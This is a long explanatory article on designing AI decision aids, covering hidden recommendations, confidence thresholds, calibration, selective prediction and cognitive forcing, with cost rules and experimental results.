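If an AI is usually right, hiding its answer discards useful information. In the house-price experiment, people who saw evidence on all three prices instead of the model's answer chose the model's price less often, by 7 percentage points when it was right and 21 points when it was wrong. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had chosen the right price, showing the prediction would lead to more correct decisions once the model was right about more than roughly 76% of houses. Some people surely chose another wrong price, so the true threshold is lower.

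Withholding the AI's answer does the most harm when the AI knows much more than the person. The primary care physicians who diagnosed photographs of skin conditions were right about three times as often with the AI's answer as without it. They probably would not have gained as much by sifting evidence on dozens of possible conditions. An extra 20 seconds per case would also matter to a grant screener working against a timer, but would matter little to a doctor considering a biopsy.

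Defenders of the design reply that it keeps expertise in use. Fregosi and colleagues warn that clinicians who routinely receive a single authoritative answer may gradually lose their diagnostic skill and become less able to notice when the answer is wrong. Some evidence supports this. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina on decisions about nutrition. People who saw an AI's explanations without recommendations learned more than people who worked without AI, but those who saw recommendations after giving their own answers showed no such gain. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, sensitivity improved most with practice among people who received no recommendations, although the groups did not differ detectably overall.

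These are small gains on simple tasks, and none of these experiments followed doctors over years of work. A hospital that withheld every recommendation would accept more mistakes now in the hope of keeping skills that might prevent mistakes later, without knowing how many it would cause or prevent. It has other ways to keep staff in practice. In an experiment with 628 people, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues found that explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the person's likely choice improved independent skill without reducing accuracy. A hospital could also withhold advice only when the system is unsure.

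Withholding every recommendation makes most sense when the expert is about as good as the AI and has time to think. It also suits decisions that depend on things the AI can't take into account. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) argues for tools that leave the conclusion to the user, partly because many decisions involve values or circumstances that no one can model. One of the trauma surgeons objected to the recommendations for the same reason.

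### Evidence can steer too

An AI can influence a decision without stating a verdict, because someone has to choose which findings and options it shows. The house-price display showed a set of positive and negative weights for each of three prices. If all three prices are equally likely to begin with, the model would have recommended the one with the highest total, so anyone can work out the model's recommendation by adding up the weights.

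The hidden answer can be wrong. For one house, all the evidence on display supported a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw that display chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Adding up weights can also exaggerate the evidence when findings overlap. In the lesion example, the asymmetric shape and the colour change might both result from the same patch of growth, in which case the table counts it twice.

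People may be less guarded against this kind of influence than against a recommendation. Trauma clinicians tended to see the gathered information as objective, although one resident pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding. The display also left out examinations that nobody had done yet, so a child with a few normal readings could look safer than the evidence justified. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that such displays should show what is missing.

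The order of the evidence matters when people decide before they have seen all of it. In about half of the trauma decisions, clinicians chose their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the child's vital signs, but before hearing the physical examination findings. They changed their first answers only 11% of the time. A system that puts the most alarming findings first could therefore produce more transfusions than one that puts them last.

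Leaving out an option may have the largest effect. Miller's skin tool highlights three diagnoses out of seven, and the judicial protocol offers two. In the Milan study, one of the two is always right, but a real system might leave out the correct diagnosis. Miller's design lets the doctor ask about any diagnosis, which helps only if the doctor thinks of the missing one.

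## Showing doubt below a threshold

Instead of hiding every recommendation, a system could keep giving them and show people which ones are doubtful.

The grant reviewer's AI could show doubt by putting a percentage beside every recommendation, such as "reject, 70% confident", or by using a verbal hedge, such as "low confidence". It could instead flag only the applications where its confidence falls below a cut-off called the disclosure threshold. Or it could mark a doubtful passage in its own explanation, such as the claim that the budget omits staff costs.

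Verbal hedges are easy to read but vague. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out that some studies treat 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

A general notice that AI can make mistakes is identical on every application, so it can't help a reviewer decide which ones to check. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) mostly knew already that AI makes mistakes, and they disliked vague reminders of it.

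When every recommendation comes with a percentage, each reviewer decides how low it must be to warrant a recheck. One might choose 90% and another 60%. With a cut-off, the organisation makes that decision once, and can base it on how serious mistakes would be. But the reviewer loses detail. If the cut-off is 75%, a flagged recommendation could have a confidence of 74% or 30%, and an unflagged one could be at 76% or 99%.

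### Where to put the cut-off

An organisation could, for example, use a simple rule to choose a threshold. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is right, C the cost of an error, r the cost of a full review and q the share of full reviews in which the reviewer still gets the answer wrong.

A reviewer who simply follows the recommendation incurs an average cost of (1 − p)C. A full review costs r, plus qC for the reviewer's own errors. The system should therefore flag the case when

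(1 − p)C > r + qC

which is the same as

p < 1 − q − r/C

The threshold is the reviewer's accuracy, 1 − q, minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. Even if reviews were free, flagging a case would be pointless when the AI was more likely to be right than the reviewer.

Suppose reviewers get 15% of full reviews wrong. Suppose also that a wrong rejection, which loses a good venture, is 10 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a wrong acceptance, which wastes some time in the next round, is 4 times as bad. The threshold is then 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.75 for rejections and 1 − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.60 for acceptances.

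At 70% confidence, then, the system should flag a recommendation to reject but not a recommendation to accept. Following the rejection costs 3.0 on average and reviewing it costs 2.5. Following the acceptance costs 1.2 and reviewing it costs 1.6. (GPT-4's 75% cut-off at MIT Solve had a different purpose: it decided what the AI recommended.)

The rule leaves out the option of reversing a recommendation without a review. If a recommendation to reject is right with probability p, accepting the application anyway costs 4p on average. When p is below about 62%, accepting costs less than a review, and the system should probably have recommended it.

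The rule also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every case, but applications that are hard for an AI to judge may be hard for people too. If reviewers got 30% of the doubtful rejections wrong instead of 15%, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. An organisation that measured its reviewers only on typical cases would then flag too many applications.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

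The p in the rule is the actual chance that a recommendation is right, but the system has only its stated confidence. The rule works only if the two match, that is, if the system is calibrated. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) gives the example of a confidence score of 0.7, which should mean a 70% chance of being correct.

Suppose the AI states 80% confidence in a group of rejections but is right on only 65% of them. Since 80% is above the 75% threshold, none of them is flagged. Following them costs 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 each on average, while a full review would cost 2.5. If the AI always overstated its confidence by 15 points, the organisation could correct for this by flagging every rejection with a stated confidence below 90%, but it would first have to discover the problem.

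One way to check an AI's stated confidence is to group its past recommendations by confidence level and count how many in each group were right. If 130 out of 200 rejections given with about 80% confidence were right, the true rate is probably between 58% and 72%, so the AI is clearly overconfident. If 13 out of 20 were right, the range would be about 43% to 82%, and the stated 80% could still be accurate.

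Rejections are especially hard to check, because a programme sees how the ventures it funds turn out but usually learns nothing more about those it rejects. It would have to give some rejected applications a full review just to measure calibration, and repeat this whenever it changed the model.

Users are unlikely to notice the problem themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people guess which of three cities a photograph showed. An AI that was right 70% of the time advised them, and it stated an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80% to different groups. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. That group followed 41% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 28% in the group whose AI stated its confidence accurately. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points,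 compared with 12 in the accurate-confidence group. An underconfident AI was about as harmful, because people rejected more of its right advice.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, so their decisions didn't improve overall. Correcting the confidence scores before anyone sees them is therefore better than warning people that the scores are inaccurate. This is even more important when a system shows only flags, because its users have no scores to compare with the results.

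### Reasons on both sides, only when unsure

A system can also change its explanation at the threshold. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) called this an adaptive explanation in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In their beer- and book-review tasks, each person judged 50 reviews as positive or negative with help from a model that was right on 84% of them. When the model's confidence was above about 89%, the system highlighted only the words that supported its answer. Below that level, it also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer.

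The model was much more accurate above the threshold, where it was right on 24 of 25 reviews, than below it, where it was right on 18 of 25. Below the threshold, people who were shown doubt agreed with the AI less often than people who always saw one-sided explanations, as the researchers had hoped. But they were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence. That remained true when a researcher, rather than an algorithm, chose the highlighted passages.

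Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. On the doubtful reviews, being suspicious of the AI wasn't enough, because people also had to work out the right answer. On the others, they had to find one confident mistake among 25 reviews, with nothing to flag it.

The choice of threshold may also have limited the benefit. The researchers used the model's median confidence so that half of the reviews would fall on each side, and left the search for a better threshold to later work. For the beer reviews, the threshold was 89%, while people working alone judged 82% of the reviews correctly. By the rule above, the threshold may therefore have cast doubt on some answers that people would have done better to accept. Everyone with AI help also saw the confidence percentage, so the comparison group already knew which answers were doubtful. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a two-sided explanation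 adds much to a well-calibrated percentage, but it can't show whether a threshold is better than no information about confidence.

### A probability in place of a paragraph

If a number does as well as an explanation, perhaps it could replace the explanation. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern from eight options. In a first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them more confident.

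The second experiment had 100 participants in five groups of 20. Each person solved ten puzzles, and in the groups with AI help, the AI was right on six of them. One group saw the AI's answer with a fluent explanation written by a language model. Another saw an answer with only a probability for each of the eight options. The researchers calculated the last row of the table afterwards, so it does not represent a group of participants.

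| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations replaced with the right answer | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Calculated policy | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The middle column gives the rate of productive overrides. People shown probabilities made 30 out of a possible 80, compared with 13 for people shown explanations. But the group shown probabilities also followed ten fewer correct recommendations, so it gave only seven more correct answers out of 200.

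The first version of the paper presented the probabilities as significantly better for both accuracy and recovery from AI errors. It gave p < .001 for differences in recovery, but it gave the same test statistic for accuracy, and the test covered six groups, including people who had no AI help. A revision in August 2026 compared only the four kinds of AI support and found p = .055 for recovery, just above the usual .05 cutoff for significance. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the revised version no longer contains the word "persuasion" and concludes that "no single support strategy is universally effective".

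The revision's caution is justified, because the two groups differed in more than the format of the help. The explanations and accompanying answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, while the probabilities came from a network designed for these puzzles. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each group so that each AI would be wrong on four, and one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Unlike a single percentage or a flag, the probabilities also showed people the AI's second choice, which gave them an alternative to consider when they doubted the first.

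The calculated policy is more relevant to thresholds. Under a rule the researchers set in advance, it took the AI's answer whenever the AI's top answer led the next one by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the answer given by the person in the probability group. The policy got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 60.5% for the people themselves.

Of the 30 productive overrides, 25 were on puzzles below the cut-off. Of the 29 correct recommendations that people did not follow, 23 were above it. Disagreeing with the AI was therefore mostly useful when its confidence was low and mostly harmful when its confidence was high, even though no one had calibrated the probabilities.

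That is encouraging for disclosure thresholds, but nobody in the experiment saw a flag. The policy's accuracy also depended on overruling people on every puzzle above the cut-off, including five on which they had correctly rejected the AI's answer. A flag that leaves the decision to the person would probably lead to lower accuracy.

The results reversed when 80 other people answered law-school admission questions with help from ChatGPT. People who saw its explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 47.0% for people who saw its stated probabilities. The model often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not that answer was right, so a threshold would have flagged few of its mistakes.

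Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can check a written explanation more easily when the problem is itself a written argument. The content of the explanations may have mattered too. The researchers' prompt asked for a sentence or two on every answer option, which may have given participants more to compare than an argument for one answer would have.

### What people do with a warning

The cost rule assumes that a flag leads to a full review, but a reviewer might instead respond by ignoring the AI and going with a first impression. If the AI recommends rejection with 70% confidence and first impressions are wrong 35% of the time, acting on a first impression costs 3.5 on average, compared with 3.0 for following the AI.

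The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues suggests this danger is real. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each one alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time.

When correct advice had a low-confidence label, people often kept their own wrong answers. The odds ratio for this tendency was 5.96 with the low label and 0.53 with the high one. People also followed wrong advice less when it had the low label, with a score of 0.14 compared with 0.46 for the high label. A low-confidence label can therefore reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, so it is worthwhile only if the labelled advice is wrong often enough.

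The study's main result is that people's accuracy improved by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was well calibrated and by 2 points when it was not. Here, "calibrated" describes a single recommendation that is either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Under the ordinary definition, a system that is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though one in ten of those answers is confidently wrong. The 20 points are therefore what people gain when confidence happens to match the answer, which even a perfectly calibrated system can't guarantee in every case. The two figures also come from different puzzles, which may explain some of the gap.

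People may also misread the warning. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent over the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain.

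Staff could easily tell which days needed action, scoring at least 0.94 out of 1 on average in every version. When asked which days were the most or least uncertain, they scored only 0.31 to 0.38 with the band. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, and a note explaining how to read the band didn't solve the problem.

The band also lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, although they did about as well on the questions both versions shared. Those questions tested whether people could read the chart, and the researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks. The study therefore can't show whether the lower confidence would have led to better or worse schedules.

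Even staff who understood the band didn't always know how to respond to it. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the band with simpler displays, such as a written warning when uncertainty passes a threshold, along with a suggested response. They didn't test this recommendation, but it fits the difficulties they observed. For the grant reviewer, "Low confidence: check the staff costs on page 4" would be more useful than "Low confidence".

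### Marking the doubtful passage

A warning about a particular passage also shows the reviewer where to look, whereas ordinary explanations can draw attention away from the evidence. In a second part of the nurse-scheduling study, the AI suggested changes to a shift plan, with or without reasons. Eye tracking showed that when the AI gave reasons, staff spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the plan. They accepted roughly 4.5 out of six suggestions either way.

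Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlights meant to make people check ChatGPT's text. 140 of Accenture's research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using this text (Fortune, 2024). Highlights in some of it marked passages as probably correct, possibly wrong or possibly incomplete. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, labels for possible errors and omissions directed people's attention to the content that needed it without making them less efficient.

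MIT Sloan reports that a moderate amount of highlighting, with two kinds of highlight, gave the best balance between accuracy and speed. Each extra highlight takes time to check, and readers can't tell where to start on a page covered in them. Flags on whole cases have the same problem. If a programme set its threshold so high that most applications were flagged, screeners working against a timer would have to skim all the flagged ones.

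These results are more useful than those from another set of puzzles because they come from realistic work. But the highlighting tool was hypothetical. A real one would have to find the doubtful passages itself, and it would miss some errors and mark some sound sentences. Its benefit would therefore depend on how often its marks were right.

Another approach is to reduce the influence of doubtful information instead of pointing it out. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied explanations that list how much each measurement contributed to a prediction, such as the quality of a wine. In one example, the wine's alcohol content was uncertain, so the system cut its contribution from +2.5 to +1.3 and gave more weight to other measurements.

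Showing people the uncertainty in each contribution helped them understand the system, but it took more time and didn't improve their decisions. Moderately reducing the weight of unreliable measurements did improve their decisions. Reducing the weight suits readers who can't check a measurement. A grant reviewer can check a claim against the budget, so marking a doubtful claim preserves more of the reviewer's discretion than playing it down without saying so.

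### Is an unflagged case safe?

When a system flags some recommendations, people may assume that the rest are right. Under the rule above, unflagged recommendations can still be wrong. For example, a recommended rejection at 76% confidence gets no flag, although nearly one in four of these rejections is wrong. The rule leaves it unflagged because following it costs 2.4 on average, while reviewing it costs 2.5.

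Most unflagged recommendations will be safer than that, but the errors add up. If a programme has 60 unflagged rejections and the AI is right on 90% of them, six good applications are set to be rejected without a warning. A reviewer can rescue them only by checking applications the system hasn't flagged.

It is still unclear whether flagging doubtful recommendations makes people less alert to errors in the unflagged ones. Testing this would require comparing how people respond to the same unflagged recommendations in two systems, one that flags doubtful cases and one that never does. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people followed wrong advice more readily when they saw a high-confidence label, which suggests a risk. But an explicit statement of high confidence is probably more persuasive than the absence of a warning.

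An organisation can reduce the risk by telling reviewers how often unflagged recommendations turn out to be wrong. "No flag: about 1 in 10 of these rejections is a mistake" is harder to misread as a guarantee than a blank space. The organisation could also send a random sample of unflagged cases for full review, without telling reviewers which cases were chosen at random. By the rule's arithmetic, most of these reviews would cost more than they saved on the application itself, but they would catch some confident mistakes. They would also supply the outcomes needed to check whether recommendations given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

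## Withholding advice when the system is unsure

An AI system can abstain, withholding a doubtful recommendation instead of showing it with a flag. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. In the grant programme, the AI scores each application, and if its confidence falls below a cut-off, the reviewer sees no recommendation and decides alone. The programme can set this cut-off much as it would for a flag. The reviewer still gets advice on all other applications, unlike with designs that never recommend anything.

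When the AI withholds a recommendation on an application, the reviewer can't be misled by a bad one or helped by a good one. Withholding advice on some applications may also affect decisions on the others, because it could change how much the reviewer trusts the advice they do see.

Abstaining on some cases can affect accuracy on the rest, and this spillover can matter more than the direct effect. If the AI abstains on 20 of 100 applications and this raises accuracy on them by 7 percentage points, the programme gains 1.4 correct decisions. If accuracy on the other 80 is only 2 points lower as a result, it loses 1.6.

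### Silence is not the same as having no AI

Developers often estimate the direct effect by simulation. For each case where the system would have abstained, they use a decision that a person once made without AI. This assumes that people who know the AI has abstained decide as they would without AI.

An early experiment in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) showed that the assumption can fail. Participants had to say whether a photograph from a wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI deferred to people on about 1% of photographs, which would leave them roughly 3 hours of sorting a month instead of 300. The researchers showed 80 of these photographs to 198 people, varying whether people learned that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. The table gives people's accuracy. The right-hand column contains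 approximate figures calculated from the reported averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told the AI had deferred but weren't shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that being told made people concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took.

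Showing the AI's predictions did harm because wrong ones lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while right ones raised it by only 5.1. At those rates, showing them would help if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on half. It was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred on, so showing its predictions across that full set would have lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

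In medicine, withholding advice had a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real hospital cases. The condition has three common causes, which can occur in any combination. The AI scored each cause separately, so it could abstain on one and still score the others. In place of a missing score, clinicians read that "the model defers to you".

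Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Some clinicians, chosen at random, saw every prediction. For the rest, the system withheld uncertain ones. The table covers only decisions for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

| | No AI | Doubtful prediction shown | Doubtful prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
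| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean "no", even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The scores that were still shown may also have drawn attention to the other causes.

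Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Tiredness may have contributed to the overall rise, since the cases without AI always came first. But tiredness can't explain why clinicians missed as many treatments when the system withheld its advice as others did when they saw mostly wrong predictions.

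The system in this study was also better at withholding wrong predictions than a real one would be, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what it withheld. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A system relying only on its own confidence would withhold many more correct ones.

### What silence does to the remaining advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured the spillover in an experiment where 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally good. People chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

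One group learned that the AI would always advise, and the other that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. Everyone received advice on the first two decisions. On two of the next four, chosen at random, the second group saw only "No advice available". Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option on those two. All the advice was correct, so abstaining couldn't make the remaining advice more accurate.

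Overall, abstention made no difference, with both groups accepting the later advice about 64% of the time. But acceptance was higher with abstention than with constant advice among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly (53% against 38%), and lower among everyone else (68% against 73%). This difference in effect between the two kinds of user was statistically significant (p = 0.016), although the drop among the less confident could be due to chance.

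What mattered was how skilled people thought they were. Their actual accuracy on earlier decisions didn't predict how they responded to abstention.

Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in accepting the AI's corrections. When their first answer was wrong, experts in both groups initially accepted the AI's correction about 60% of the time. Later, acceptance was 67% among those whose AI had sometimes withheld advice and 41% among those who had always received it. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

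Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears experts out, because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own view. Experts in the abstention group reported less mental effort, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. Abstention raised experts' acceptance by 15 points, but the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of those points.

Another explanation is that the AI's advice annoyed the comparison group. On two decisions, it told people in that group to choose the other good option, even if they had already picked a good one. As a result, the AI disagreed with them about three times before the final decisions, compared with once in the abstention group. The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreements became less receptive, but they could check this with only 55 experts, and the number of disagreements depended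 partly on how often those experts had been wrong. An AI that confirmed good choices might not have lost the experts' attention.

The experiment shows that withholding advice can reduce under-reliance among confident people. Its main limitation is that the AI never gave wrong advice, so we don't know whether those people would also accept more bad advice. They might reason that an AI that speaks only when it has something useful to say must be right. Their stated confidence in its recommendations didn't detectably rise, which is mildly reassuring.

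The direct effect of withholding advice was that people made worse decisions. Over the four decisions that included those without advice, people in the abstention group ended up with a good option 83% of the time, compared with 91% in the other group. The loss should be smaller with a real system, because it would withhold its less reliable advice.

The researchers suggest that the system withhold advice from confident users when it is unsure, and always advise everyone else. A programme could use a short questionnaire to identify its confident reviewers, but people who only think they are good at the job would then get less help.

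### Deciding who handles which case

An organisation could also let the AI decide cases where its confidence is high. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for choosing which cases to automate, which to give to people, and what to tell those people.

Suppose an AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, and its probabilities are well calibrated. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x gets the answer right. The organisation should give the case to a person when

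V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

and automate it otherwise. V can be measured by showing people the AI's probabilities and recording how often they are right. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on which other cases the organisation has automated.

To measure V, the researchers had 1,501 people each check 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. People could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. When the AI gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by following it. When it gave a 57% chance, they were right 64% of the time, which was better than following it. The best policy was to give people the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69%, a little under half of them, and automate the rest.

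The researchers then tested five policies on new participants. The table also includes full automation for comparison. The average times cover all statements, with zero for automated ones.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
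| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the remaining cases made no detectable difference. A probability near 50% contains little information, so people lose little when it is hidden.

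But the two most accurate policies remove people's discretion in cases where the AI is confident, so nobody can override it even when it is wrong. This raised accuracy because people had used that discretion badly, mainly through overconfidence in their own information. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight.

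The three-signal policy comes closest to abstention among the policies that leave every decision to a person. People saw a probability of 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on whether the AI leaned towards false, was unsure or leaned towards true. The 57% signal added little information, since 65% of all statements were true. People did as well with these signals as with exact probabilities, which suggests that an AI can withhold advice on uncertain cases without losing much of the benefit.

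In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web access. It was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would still leave about 14% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy by only 0.3 points over full automation. If people made every decision while seeing the model's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o, but they suggest that having people make every decision loses more accuracy as models improve.

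### When an answer is always available

People can abstain too. A reviewer who can't judge an application could say so and pass it to a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people are less likely to abstain when AI always offers an answer. These are the five experiments in which wrong suggestions cut people's accuracy to about a third.

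The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult an AI declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

Financial incentives restored only a little of this caution. In the fourth experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those without AI declined 41% of the questions and answered 27% correctly, so they lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI declined 8% and answered 16% correctly, so they lost about 6 cents per question.

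The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the results don't show how much harm an AI does in ordinary use by always giving an answer. With a reliable AI, participants would usually be sensible to use its answer instead of saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible here because the advice was so poor. But participants had little way of knowing that, and many were probably used to getting good answers from AI. Abandoning their own correct answers is harder to defend. Some participants must have done this, because overall they answered more questions with AI but got fewer right.

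The experiments compared an AI that always answered with no AI at all. They didn't test whether people would abstain more readily if the AI sometimes abstained, though that seems a natural conclusion. The clinicians' response to silence is a reason not to treat an AI that abstains as equivalent to having no AI.

### Left alone with the hardest cases

When a system withholds advice because it is unsure, people get help with the easier cases but not the hard ones. Individual volunteers had classified ordinary wildlife photographs with about 96% accuracy. But on the deferred photographs that the AI got wrong, participants who didn't see its prediction were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Hiding the prediction kept them from being misled, but it didn't help them see animals that were too far away.

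The fact-checkers coped better than the people looking at photographs. Without any AI, they were right on 64% of the statements the AI was unsure about, not far below their 69% on all statements. This is probably because they could search the web and the AI couldn't, whereas the people looking at photographs had the same picture as the AI.

Withholding advice makes most sense when the person can find out something that the system doesn't know. A doctor can examine the patient again, and a grant reviewer can ask an applicant about missing staff costs. If the reviewer has only the same file and two minutes to read it, withholding advice leaves the reviewer to guess and to take the blame if the guess is wrong.

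Defenders of abstention can reply that showing a doubtful recommendation didn't help much either in the fact-checking experiment. But a system that withholds its verdict could still list the missing facts, or send the case to two reviewers. Automating the statements the system was confident about cut people's total time by more than half, and the time saved would be enough for a second person to check many of the others.

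A programme can check whether its reviewers resemble the fact-checkers or the people looking at photographs. It could have them decide a sample of low-confidence applications with the "no recommendation" message on screen, then compare their decisions and the AI's withheld recommendations with an expert panel's decisions. If the reviewers did no better than the AI, withholding advice would not by itself improve decisions on those applications.

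## Starting from the person's own answer: meals and exercise

A system that withholds doubtful advice leaves people to decide some cases alone. A designer can instead ask people to make an initial decision on every case before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis make doctors stop and think.

Krzysztof Gajos's group at Harvard ran two experiments on designs that build on a person's own judgement. In 2021 it tested ways to make people think before using an AI's advice, and in 2025 it tested explanations that start from the answer a person would probably give.

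### Six ways to get advice about a meal

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to cut the carbohydrates. Participants chose one of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then used a second list to choose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. Random guessing would get both choices right about 1% of the time.

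The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in three meals out of four. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Given a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

There were six conditions:

- People with no AI saw only the photograph and the two lists.
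- People with an explanation also saw which ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each.
- People with a confidence prompt saw the same explanation, plus the AI's percentage confidence, but only when the AI was unsure.
- People who decided first answered without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
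- People who had to ask saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- People who had to wait saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion and explanation.

The three forcing designs make people decide first, ask or wait before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own view beforehand, or to read the explanation more carefully because they had chosen to see it.

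The analysis covers 199 online workers, most of whom tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each design. The table groups the two ordinary designs together, with and without the confidence prompt, and does the same for the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
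| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When people chose an ingredient, forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI, and forcing didn't improve decisions overall.

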